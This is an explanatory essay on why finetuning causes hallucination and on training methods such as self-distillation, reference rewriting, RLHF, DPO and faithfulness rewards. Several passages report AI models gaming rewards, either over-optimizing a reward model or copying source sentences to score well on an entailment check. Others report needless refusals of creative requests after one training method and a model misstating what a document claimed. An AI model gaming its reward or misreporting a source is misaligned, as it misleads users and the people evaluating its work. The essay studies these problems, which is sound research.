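Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which traces the problem to demonstrators who may know more than the model. Anyone with the source can see that a divergent reference goes beyond it, but whether a reference goes beyond a model's knowledge depends on the model. The same answer may suit a large model and harm a small one, and the people who write references usually can't tell which it will do.

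### Sorting facts by what a model knows

To test the argument, researchers first have to find out which facts a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short questions built from the Wikidata database. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the answer formed by always taking the most likely token, plus 16 sampled answers. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four groups:

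| Group | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

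A fact could still be in the weights after 170 failed attempts to elicit it. But sorting the questions into known and unknown seems to work, since none of the finetuned models compared got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then finetuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew.

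The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to then, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set hardly changed the result. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the more accuracy had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

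$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N's count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, but this isn't an independent check, because the team fitted the equation to these same runs.

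Training on one group at a time shows where the lost accuracy comes from:

| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | After 50 passes | Highly known test questions, at the peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

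After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had once answered reliably. Training on "maybe known" facts worked best. It raised accuracy on other "maybe known" facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts, so a developer who keeps only highly known facts loses some accuracy.

The harm also extended to kinds of question not in the training set. For instance, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places made it worse at naming who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the behavioral account, since the two kinds of fact are largely unrelated.

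They also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered 34% of all questions correctly and 21% incorrectly. The model trained on the real answers got 39% right and 61% wrong. Relabelling therefore removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about a tenth of the right ones, which is a good trade for most uses.

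### Forgetting known facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain the same decline as forgetting. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. Within one or two passes over the training data, the model had learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts, so the decline came from training on unknown facts rather than from finetuning itself.

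They then looked for a way to teach the new facts without losing the old ones:

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT on the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This is useful for teaching a format or a style. Self-distillation protected the old facts nearly as well, losing about 2 points from the peak, and the model still learned the new ones.

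In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then continued on the full set with a second term in the loss. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss at each position is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y) + \lambda \sum_k \pi_{\text{old}}(k) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(k)}{\pi_\theta(k)}$$

where y is the reference token, k runs over the vocabulary, and λ, which they set to 1, is the weight of the second term. That term is the KL divergence from the frozen copy to the model in training. Unlike in on-policy distillation, both read the reference text, not text that the student has generated.

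A model can learn a new fact even while a penalty ties it to a frozen copy that gives that fact low probability. With λ = 1, the loss at a position is lowest at the average of the usual SFT target and the old distribution. Suppose an invented town is in Greece, and the frozen copy gives "Greece" 0.05 and "Italy" 0.40. The optimum is then 0.525 for "Greece" and 0.20 for "Italy". "Greece" is now the most likely answer, but the probabilities of the other countries are only halved, whereas standard SFT would push them all toward zero. In this simplified version, sampling from the model would still give the wrong country almost half the time.

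The old proportions among the likely answers seem to matter most. Applying the penalty only to the frozen copy's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which ended at 85% to 86% on held-out facts with standard SFT and about 95% with self-distillation. On these larger models, training the whole attention block no longer prevented forgetting, and the team had to train only one of its weight matrices.

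Kaplan and colleagues also finetuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts are incidental. Accuracy on known facts ended at 79.5% with standard SFT and 85.2% with self-distillation, and response quality was about equal. The accuracy test had only 229 questions, so the gap is 13 answers.

### Names that resemble known names

Kaplan and colleagues designed another experiment to find out why models forget. It compares the behavioral account with two others. One is that the model runs out of capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The other is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs known facts that the model represents similarly.

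One experiment trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the answers and the training procedure were the same for both kinds, and the model learned all the new facts either way. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

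Names with one or two pieces replaced by parts of an identifier gave intermediate results. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the names and those of real cities, measured before finetuning, where 1 means the same direction.

| Invented places (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
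| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Interference predicts that the names would do more harm than the identifiers, as they did. If the harm came only from rewarding the model for answering without knowledge, both should have been equally harmful. Limited capacity doesn't explain the difference either, because the model had to store a million facts in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues also found further signs of interference inside the model. Its representations of known places drifted by about 11% when it learned name-like places, but only by about 5% with identifiers or with self-distillation.

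To explain why similarity matters, they treat the model as a memory that links a vector k for each name to a vector u for each answer. One training step on a new name j with answer a then changes the score of any answer y for a known name h by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two names' vectors are. The model loses a known fact once accumulated changes push a wrong answer's score above the right one's.

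The theory gets the order of the four conditions right but not the amounts of forgetting. Under the theory, forgetting should grow with the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the known name. With the similarities in the table, that product is at least 20 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Raw cosine similarity is probably a poor measure of the relevant overlap, since even unrelated texts can score fairly high on it. Kaplan and colleagues offer the theory only for predicting rankings.

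The experiment is strong evidence against the simplest behavioral account, but it doesn't rule out a subtler version. A random identifier looks nothing like a real place name, so the model could learn to make up answers for identifiers without changing how it answers questions about Milan. This behavior would carry over more when an invented name is closer to a real one, which would produce the same pattern.

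The experiment also measures only whether the model still correctly answers questions about facts it knew. Schulman's worry applies equally to questions the model can't answer, where it should abstain but guesses, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test that. Interference could well explain the forgetting while the behavioral account explains the guessing. Their experiment with invented places used a single kind of question, so it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm spread to unrelated questions. It's also unclear whether the forgotten facts are gone or only harder to recall.

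### Fitting the references to the model

An alternative to self-distillation, which changes the loss, is to change the references so that they contain only what the model knows. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) begins with a test on biographies. When Llama 2 7B could use retrieved documents, 55.4% of the facts in its biographies were correct, compared with 39.1% when it wrote from memory. But finetuning on the retrieval-based biographies produced a slightly less accurate model than finetuning on those written from memory (35.7% against 37.9%). Accuracy fell much further, to 23.5%, when the model was trained with DPO to prefer the retrieval-based biographies to its own.

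To avoid training a model on facts it does not know, FLAME sorts prompts by whether the answer needs facts. It keeps the human references for prompts that don't, such as a request for a story, and uses the base model's own answers as references for the rest. With Llama 2 70B and about 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers, FLAME raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Errors per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The model followed instructions about as well as before. With five examples in its prompt, the base model reached 53.1% correct facts, higher than either finetuned model.

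A model's own answers are a rough guide to what it knows, because it also makes things up. *Stick to What You Know*, from August 2026, introduces a more careful method called Recall Rewrite:

1. Split the reference into single claims, and keep any that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, have a stronger model write five differently worded questions about it.
3. Sample two answers to each question from the base model, and have the stronger model judge whether each answer supports or contradicts the claim.
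4. Count the claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.
5. Have the stronger model rewrite the reference without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

Suppose a reference says that the Commodore 64 came out in August 1982. If the base model answers two of the five questions with that date and the other three with a different one, the procedure removes the claim. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims passed. The procedure tests only whether the base model recalls a claim, so a false claim would also pass if the model made the same mistake.

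The researchers finetuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 Open Assistant prompts with different versions of the references, then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. They also compared two other methods, UNIT-cut and Evidence Rewrite. UNIT-cut drops claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, like FLAME, starts from the base model's answers, but it keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the other columns.

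| References | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed nearly four fifths of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, because the model refused to write about half of the people. The biographies it did write contained about 10 supported claims each, as many as the original model's, and about 8 unsupported ones instead of 18. Some of that improvement comes from which people the model skipped. The original model had made things up about almost all of them, so skipping them would raise the share of supported claims even if no biography got better.

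UNIT-cut may be the better choice for users who want the most information, since it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. With Recall Rewrite, the model also refused some requests for no good reason, turning down 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, most of them for creative writing.

FLAME helped in the original study but had no effect here. A 4-billion-parameter model has learned fewer facts than a 70-billion-parameter one, so its own answers probably contain more falsehoods, which training on those answers would reinforce. Checking the answers against Wikipedia did help, which fits this explanation.

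A further test held the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed, and varied only which factual claims the other references kept:

| Known claims among those kept | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals, yet only the first model learned to refuse often. The other two were also trained on references that stated facts they didn't know. The behavioral account predicts this difference, which is evidence about the guessing that Kaplan and colleagues did not test. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and the references also differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the last.

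Later training stages can have similar effects. The released Olmo 3 7B model, after SFT, DPO and RL, refused to write 229 of the biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported (4,860 claims). With Recall Rewrite on the same base model, 47.3% of claims were supported (3,730 claims). On a broader set of topics, 82.7% of claims were supported with Recall Rewrite, compared with 78.5% for the released model.

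### Facts that the data cannot settle

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that fits its reference text well would still state falsehoods, even if every reference were true and the model never forgot anything. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which no one can work out from other facts. It doesn't cover facts that can be worked out, such as the sum of two numbers.

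The theorem uses an idea from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a training set contains a million birthday statements, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the set doesn't contain that person's birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements from the same kind of text will give birthdays that the training set doesn't contain.

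A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur in real text, so it has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell which of the 365 dates is right for a given person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. Its hallucination rate is therefore at least about 20%, minus any miscalibration and some small corrections.

That version has no prompts, and the model can't decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. With probability at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on N examples of arbitrary facts satisfies

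$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of prompts that occur exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to prompt c, which is 364 for a birthday, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model's error rate is at least 18%. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

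Training on log loss produces calibration almost automatically. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own outputs that have more than a certain probability under the model and the same share for the training text. If δ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above that level by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities so that they sum to one, would lower the loss. A model that has reached a minimum and is flexible enough to make this adjustment must therefore have a δ near zero.

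A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and declined everything else. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their theorem shows that abstaining can raise the loss. Suppose the references answer 95% of birthday questions and decline 5%, and nothing in a question indicates whether it will be answered. As with the drummers' bands, the expected loss is lowest if the model matches the references and answers 95% of the time, even for unfamiliar people, for whom 364 of every 365 answers will be wrong. A model that usually declined would be more truthful but have a higher loss.

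Changing the references can remove this conflict. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced answers with "I don't know", they in effect lowered the singleton rate, which counts only prompts with real answers. A model could then be calibrated and still decline unfamiliar questions. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little incentive to train models this way, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

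The bound applies best to training sets the size of a pretraining corpus. For the 3,468 Open Assistant prompts, the third term alone is about 1.4, so the bound is below zero. Evidence about finetuning on small sets therefore has to come from experiments like those above.

It also has much less force when the source is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues derive their results from a more general inequality, given here without prompts:

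$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous outputs, and err_iiv is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to tell the two apart ("is it valid?"). For a stranger's birthday that error rate is high, because nothing in the data separates the right date from the wrong ones. But the notice about Mill Lane bridge separates "closes in May" from "closes in June", so a model that reads it well can have an err_iiv near zero, and the inequality is then consistent with the model making no errors. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no clear statistical reason for hallucination when a source is given, since software could compare each output with the source and discard the erroneous ones.

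This reasoning assumes that the source determines every fact in the references. If a drummer's band is in the reference but not in the table, it is as arbitrary as a birthday, and a calibrated model has to guess it.

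## Training on judgements of outputs instead of reference text

A developer can also train a model by judging what it writes. The model generates several outputs for the same input, people or another model judge them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The developer then needs references only to give the model a reasonable starting point.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the original case for this approach at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They objected that maximum-likelihood training treats serious and trivial errors alike, pushes the model to give probability to bad references, and never trains the model on its own text. In principle, judging the model's own outputs addresses all three problems, because a judge sees the mistakes the model makes and can penalise a wrong death toll more than a clumsy word. In practice, the result depends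 on what the judge notices and prefers.

### Learning from human comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues worked with about 123,000 Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. They first finetuned GPT-style models on these summaries with NLL, and then repeated three steps:

1. Collect summaries of a post from several sources, including the current model and the reference, and ask a paid labeler which of two is better.
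2. Train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.
3. Train the summarization model with reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is a copy of the finetuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for post x and summary y. If the labeler chose y⁺ over y⁻, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

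Suppose the reward model gives "Bridge closes in May" a score of 1.5 and "Bridge closes in June" a score of 0.5. It then predicts that a labeler will choose "May" with probability σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 nats if the labeler does so and 1.31 if not. This is still maximum-likelihood training, but the model predicts which of two texts a labeler will choose instead of predicting the words of a reference text.

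In the third step, the summarization model π receives one reward for each complete summary:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes summaries that have become much more likely than they were under the SFT model. Its average over the new model's samples is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the SFT model. This penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the texts the reward model was trained on.

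With unlimited capacity and perfect optimization, the best model for this reward would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the SFT model writes only the two headlines above, "May" 80% of the time and "June" 20%. If β = 0.5 and the reward model scores "May" higher by 1, training multiplies the 4-to-1 odds in favor of "May" by e², or about 7.4, and the wrong month falls to about 3%. If the reward model scored both headlines equally, the wrong month would stay at 20%, because training reduces only the errors that lower the score.

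### What the feedback changed

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries that could include more. Controlling for length lowered the feedback models' preference rate by about 5 points. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training, and labelers still preferred the feedback model to the references about 65% of the time after controlling for length.

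Labelers also rated accuracy, meaning how far the post supports the summary's claims. The models trained on feedback scored higher than the supervised ones on this too, but their largest gain was in covering the post's important points.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on edited summaries. When they reversed the roles of the people in a reference summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when an edit improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

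When labelers compared two summaries from the feedback model, they preferred the one with the higher log-probability under the supervised model at most 50% of the time. The reward model agreed with them on 62% of such pairs. But a reward model is reliable only on texts similar to those it was trained on. Training with a weak KL penalty improved summaries at first and then made them worse, until higher reward scores corresponded to lower human preference.

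The gap between 61% and 43% doesn't show that judgements are a better use of money than references. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the team couldn't afford to test a supervised model trained on an equally expensive set of well-written references. The supervised model it did test was trained on Reddit posters' own summaries, which were free and often poor.

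### Preference optimization without a reward model

The formula for the best model also leads to a simpler method, DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) depends only on the input. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so c(x) cancels. Substituting the model in training for π* gives the DPO loss that SCOPE also uses, with the labelers' choices in place of references and unfaithful texts.

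DPO therefore trains directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. A weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall even when both the preferred and the rejected text become less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between their rewards.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested another method of this kind on the same Reddit data. Its loss stops pushing the two texts apart once the better one is sufficiently more likely, and an ordinary NLL term keeps the model close to where it started. They also tried a simpler use of judgements, which was to pick the best of eight samples from the model and continue SFT on those. A ranking model trained on the human comparisons compared each system's summaries with the references:

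| Training | Average words | Ranked above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Then SFT on summaries that people had preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Then SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, on ranked pairs of samples | 37.5 | 85.5% |

NLL training can thus benefit from judgements when they are used to choose the references. Contrasting good samples with worse ones improved the results further, although the summaries also became much longer. The ranking model used to score the systems in this table had also helped to train the last two, which favours them, but human raters ranked the systems in the same order. On 100 posts, they chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time.

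The same raters saw little change in factual accuracy. They called 94.2% of the references factual, 94.9% of the SFT summaries and 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries. With three raters for each post, the gain over SFT amounts to about five ratings out of roughly 300, which could easily be chance. The raters clearly preferred the SLiC-HF summaries, but mostly for reasons other than factual accuracy.

### Why judgements should add anything

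Human comparisons contain information that references lack, but it is less clear why training a reward model on them and then using it to score new samples should help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that sampling from a model creates no new information about human preferences, and that a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any. They prove that this two-stage method reaches the same solution as fitting the text generator directly to the comparisons, provided that the reward model and the generator can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimization is exact.

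In practice the two-stage method works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two on the Reddit task, using DPO for both so that the optimizer couldn't explain the result. Offline DPO trained the model on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed the training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Nearly tripling the number of posts for online DPO barely helped further, so the number of samples is unlikely to explain the gap.

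Their explanation is that checking is often easier than generating. A program can recognize a good route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it needs the right direction at every junction. If a good judge is simpler than a good writer, a model can learn to judge from fewer comparisons, and training then only has to search among writers that are best according to some simple judge.

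This theory predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking an output is no easier than generating one. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO gained at most about 1 point over offline DPO when summaries could have only two words. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, because a judge would have to memorize the references and could then write them out. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best samples about as well as one of equal size. I find this fairly convincing for Reddit summaries, but both methods learned from preferences, so the experiment doesn't directly explain why either should beat SFT.

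Reinforcement learning that still relies on the reference text does not have the same advantage. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let models reason before answering and rewarded them with the log-probability of the reference answer. On long answers and proofs, this method only matched SFT, and the models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The comparison favours SFT because SFT optimizes that log-probability directly. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning will not add much unless it uses a judgement that differs from likelihood. Rewarding the plain probability of the reference failed altogether on long answers, because the chance of producing one exactly is close to zero.

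### When a text is easier to check than to write

Checking a summary is easier than writing one when a short passage of the source settles each claim and the judge can take the claims one at a time. For example, a judge can check "Bridge closes in May" by finding one date in the original notice. A model writing a good summary of that notice has to choose what matters, put it in order and get every detail right.

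A judge without the source loses most of this advantage, because a judge working from memory often has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. A judge with a search engine or a database does better because it can again check the output against a source.

Some errors are hard to detect even with the source available. A judge has to read the whole report to verify the claim "the report does not discuss costs". Omissions are also hard to detect, and the clinical-note judges described earlier detected added or altered facts far better than missing ones. A claim that combines several passages, or that depends on what a medical term implies, may take as much expertise to check as to write.

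Current judges also make many mistakes on ordinary cases. In the FACTS sample, 68 of 320 responses, or 21%, contained ungrounded claims. Discarding every response that GPT-5 flagged would have left 205, of which 22, or 11%, contained ungrounded claims. That is a useful improvement for a single round of filtering, but repeated training is riskier because the model keeps changing in response to the judge. Errors that the judge catches become rare, but those it misses can spread if they come with features it scores highly, such as extra detail.

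### Does supervised finetuning only memorize?

Another argument for training on judgements is that it carries over better to new situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, directions such as "north" and "east" became "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps that were correct under the new rules:

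| Task | Before this training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. Chu and colleagues started the RL runs from a model already trained with SFT, which they found necessary to stabilize the format of its answers.

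Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to training prompts that never change. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands 1 to 4. When the researchers kept the renamed commands in the prompt but had their software accept only the original words, the model solved 93%. It had learned the puzzle but ignored the instruction about which commands to use, because that instruction had been the same in every training example.

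Using random words for the commands during SFT raised success with unfamiliar commands to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the references raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for RL. The RL baseline may have been weak, since with a Llama model it solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. RL still did better on one of the hardest tests, card games with five cards, where the Llama model solved 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

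A second reply is that RL often learns from more data, since it uses several attempts at each mathematics problem while SFT often gets one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem scored lower than RL. SFT came close to RL with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had seen. It matched RL's score when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to equal RL's total. With that amount of data, a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

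In both replies, SFT did best with references from a model already trained with RL. The replies show that imitation can pass on good behavior once a model has learned it, but judgements of correctness had helped to produce those references. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the published comparisons differ in training length and in whether the references include reasoning, and that many measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

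*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), however, offers evidence in RL's favor by comparing models' internal features after SFT and RL. SFT quickly added highly specialized features, while RL changed the base model's representations less. Disabling a small set of features made the RL model worse, and amplifying the same features in the base model improved it on tasks outside the training data. RL may therefore preserve general abilities better in a typical setup, even if the slogan is too strong.

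None of these studies measured faithfulness, but the fixed-prompt problem is similar to the problem with the finetuned financial model that kept generating made-up amounts of money. More varied training examples could plausibly fix both.

### Rewards for staying close to the source

A developer who wants faithful summaries can reward faithfulness directly, for instance with an entailment model's estimate of whether the source implies the output. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, the model writes a group of outputs for each source, and each output's reward becomes an advantage:

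$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight summaries pass the check and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0, each passing summary has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. Unlike NLL, this objective penalizes an unsupported claim even when the reference contains it.

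The easiest way to earn the reward is to copy a sentence from the source, because the source certainly implies any sentence it contains. A leaflet summary that says only "Take two tablets a day" would get a nearly perfect score even though it leaves out the warning about alcohol.

A small difference in reward can cause this. Suppose the SFT model copies one sentence 5% of the time and writes a real summary otherwise. The entailment model scores copies at 0.99 and real summaries at 0.90, because its predictions are less confident for paraphrases. The formula for the best model then gives a copying rate of 24% with β = 0.05 and 83% with β = 0.02. A stronger KL penalty limits the copying but also limits how far training can remove real errors.

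Training on human judgements can also encourage copying. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier OpenAI model trained on human feedback became highly extractive, mostly copying passages, and that its labelers preferred such summaries. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' own labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summaries.

A second reward for completeness can discourage answers that avoid the request, which FACTS Grounding marks as failures. But model judges are worst at assessing completeness, so it is likely to be noisier and easier to game than the first reward.

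Training against unfaithful text, as SCOPE does, has worked better than one might expect from these problems. But SCOPE's unfaithful examples mostly add details missing from the source, and its tests covered ordinary subjects. A different failure occurs when a model interprets the source correctly but its own answer would conflict with it.

### When preference training changes what a source claims

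*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, by Pardis Sadat Zahraei and colleagues, gives models documents that assert something false or offensive and asks for a summary. One document concluded that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was told to report only what the document said, but it wrote that an international study had found consistent evidence refuting this claim. A reader of the summary would believe the document said the opposite of what it did.

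The researchers built 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair share a template of about 264 words that presents a claim as the result of a large study. Models generally agree with the claim in one document but not with the claim in the other. Some claims concern health, science or social groups, others are plain facts or mathematics, and a control group covers subjective questions on which models take no firm position. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement.

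The main measure is the share of faithful summaries for agreeable documents minus the share for disagreeable ones. Because only the claim changes within a pair, a difficult layout or subject can't explain the gap. The table gives it in percentage points after each stage of training:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Final model, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
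| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

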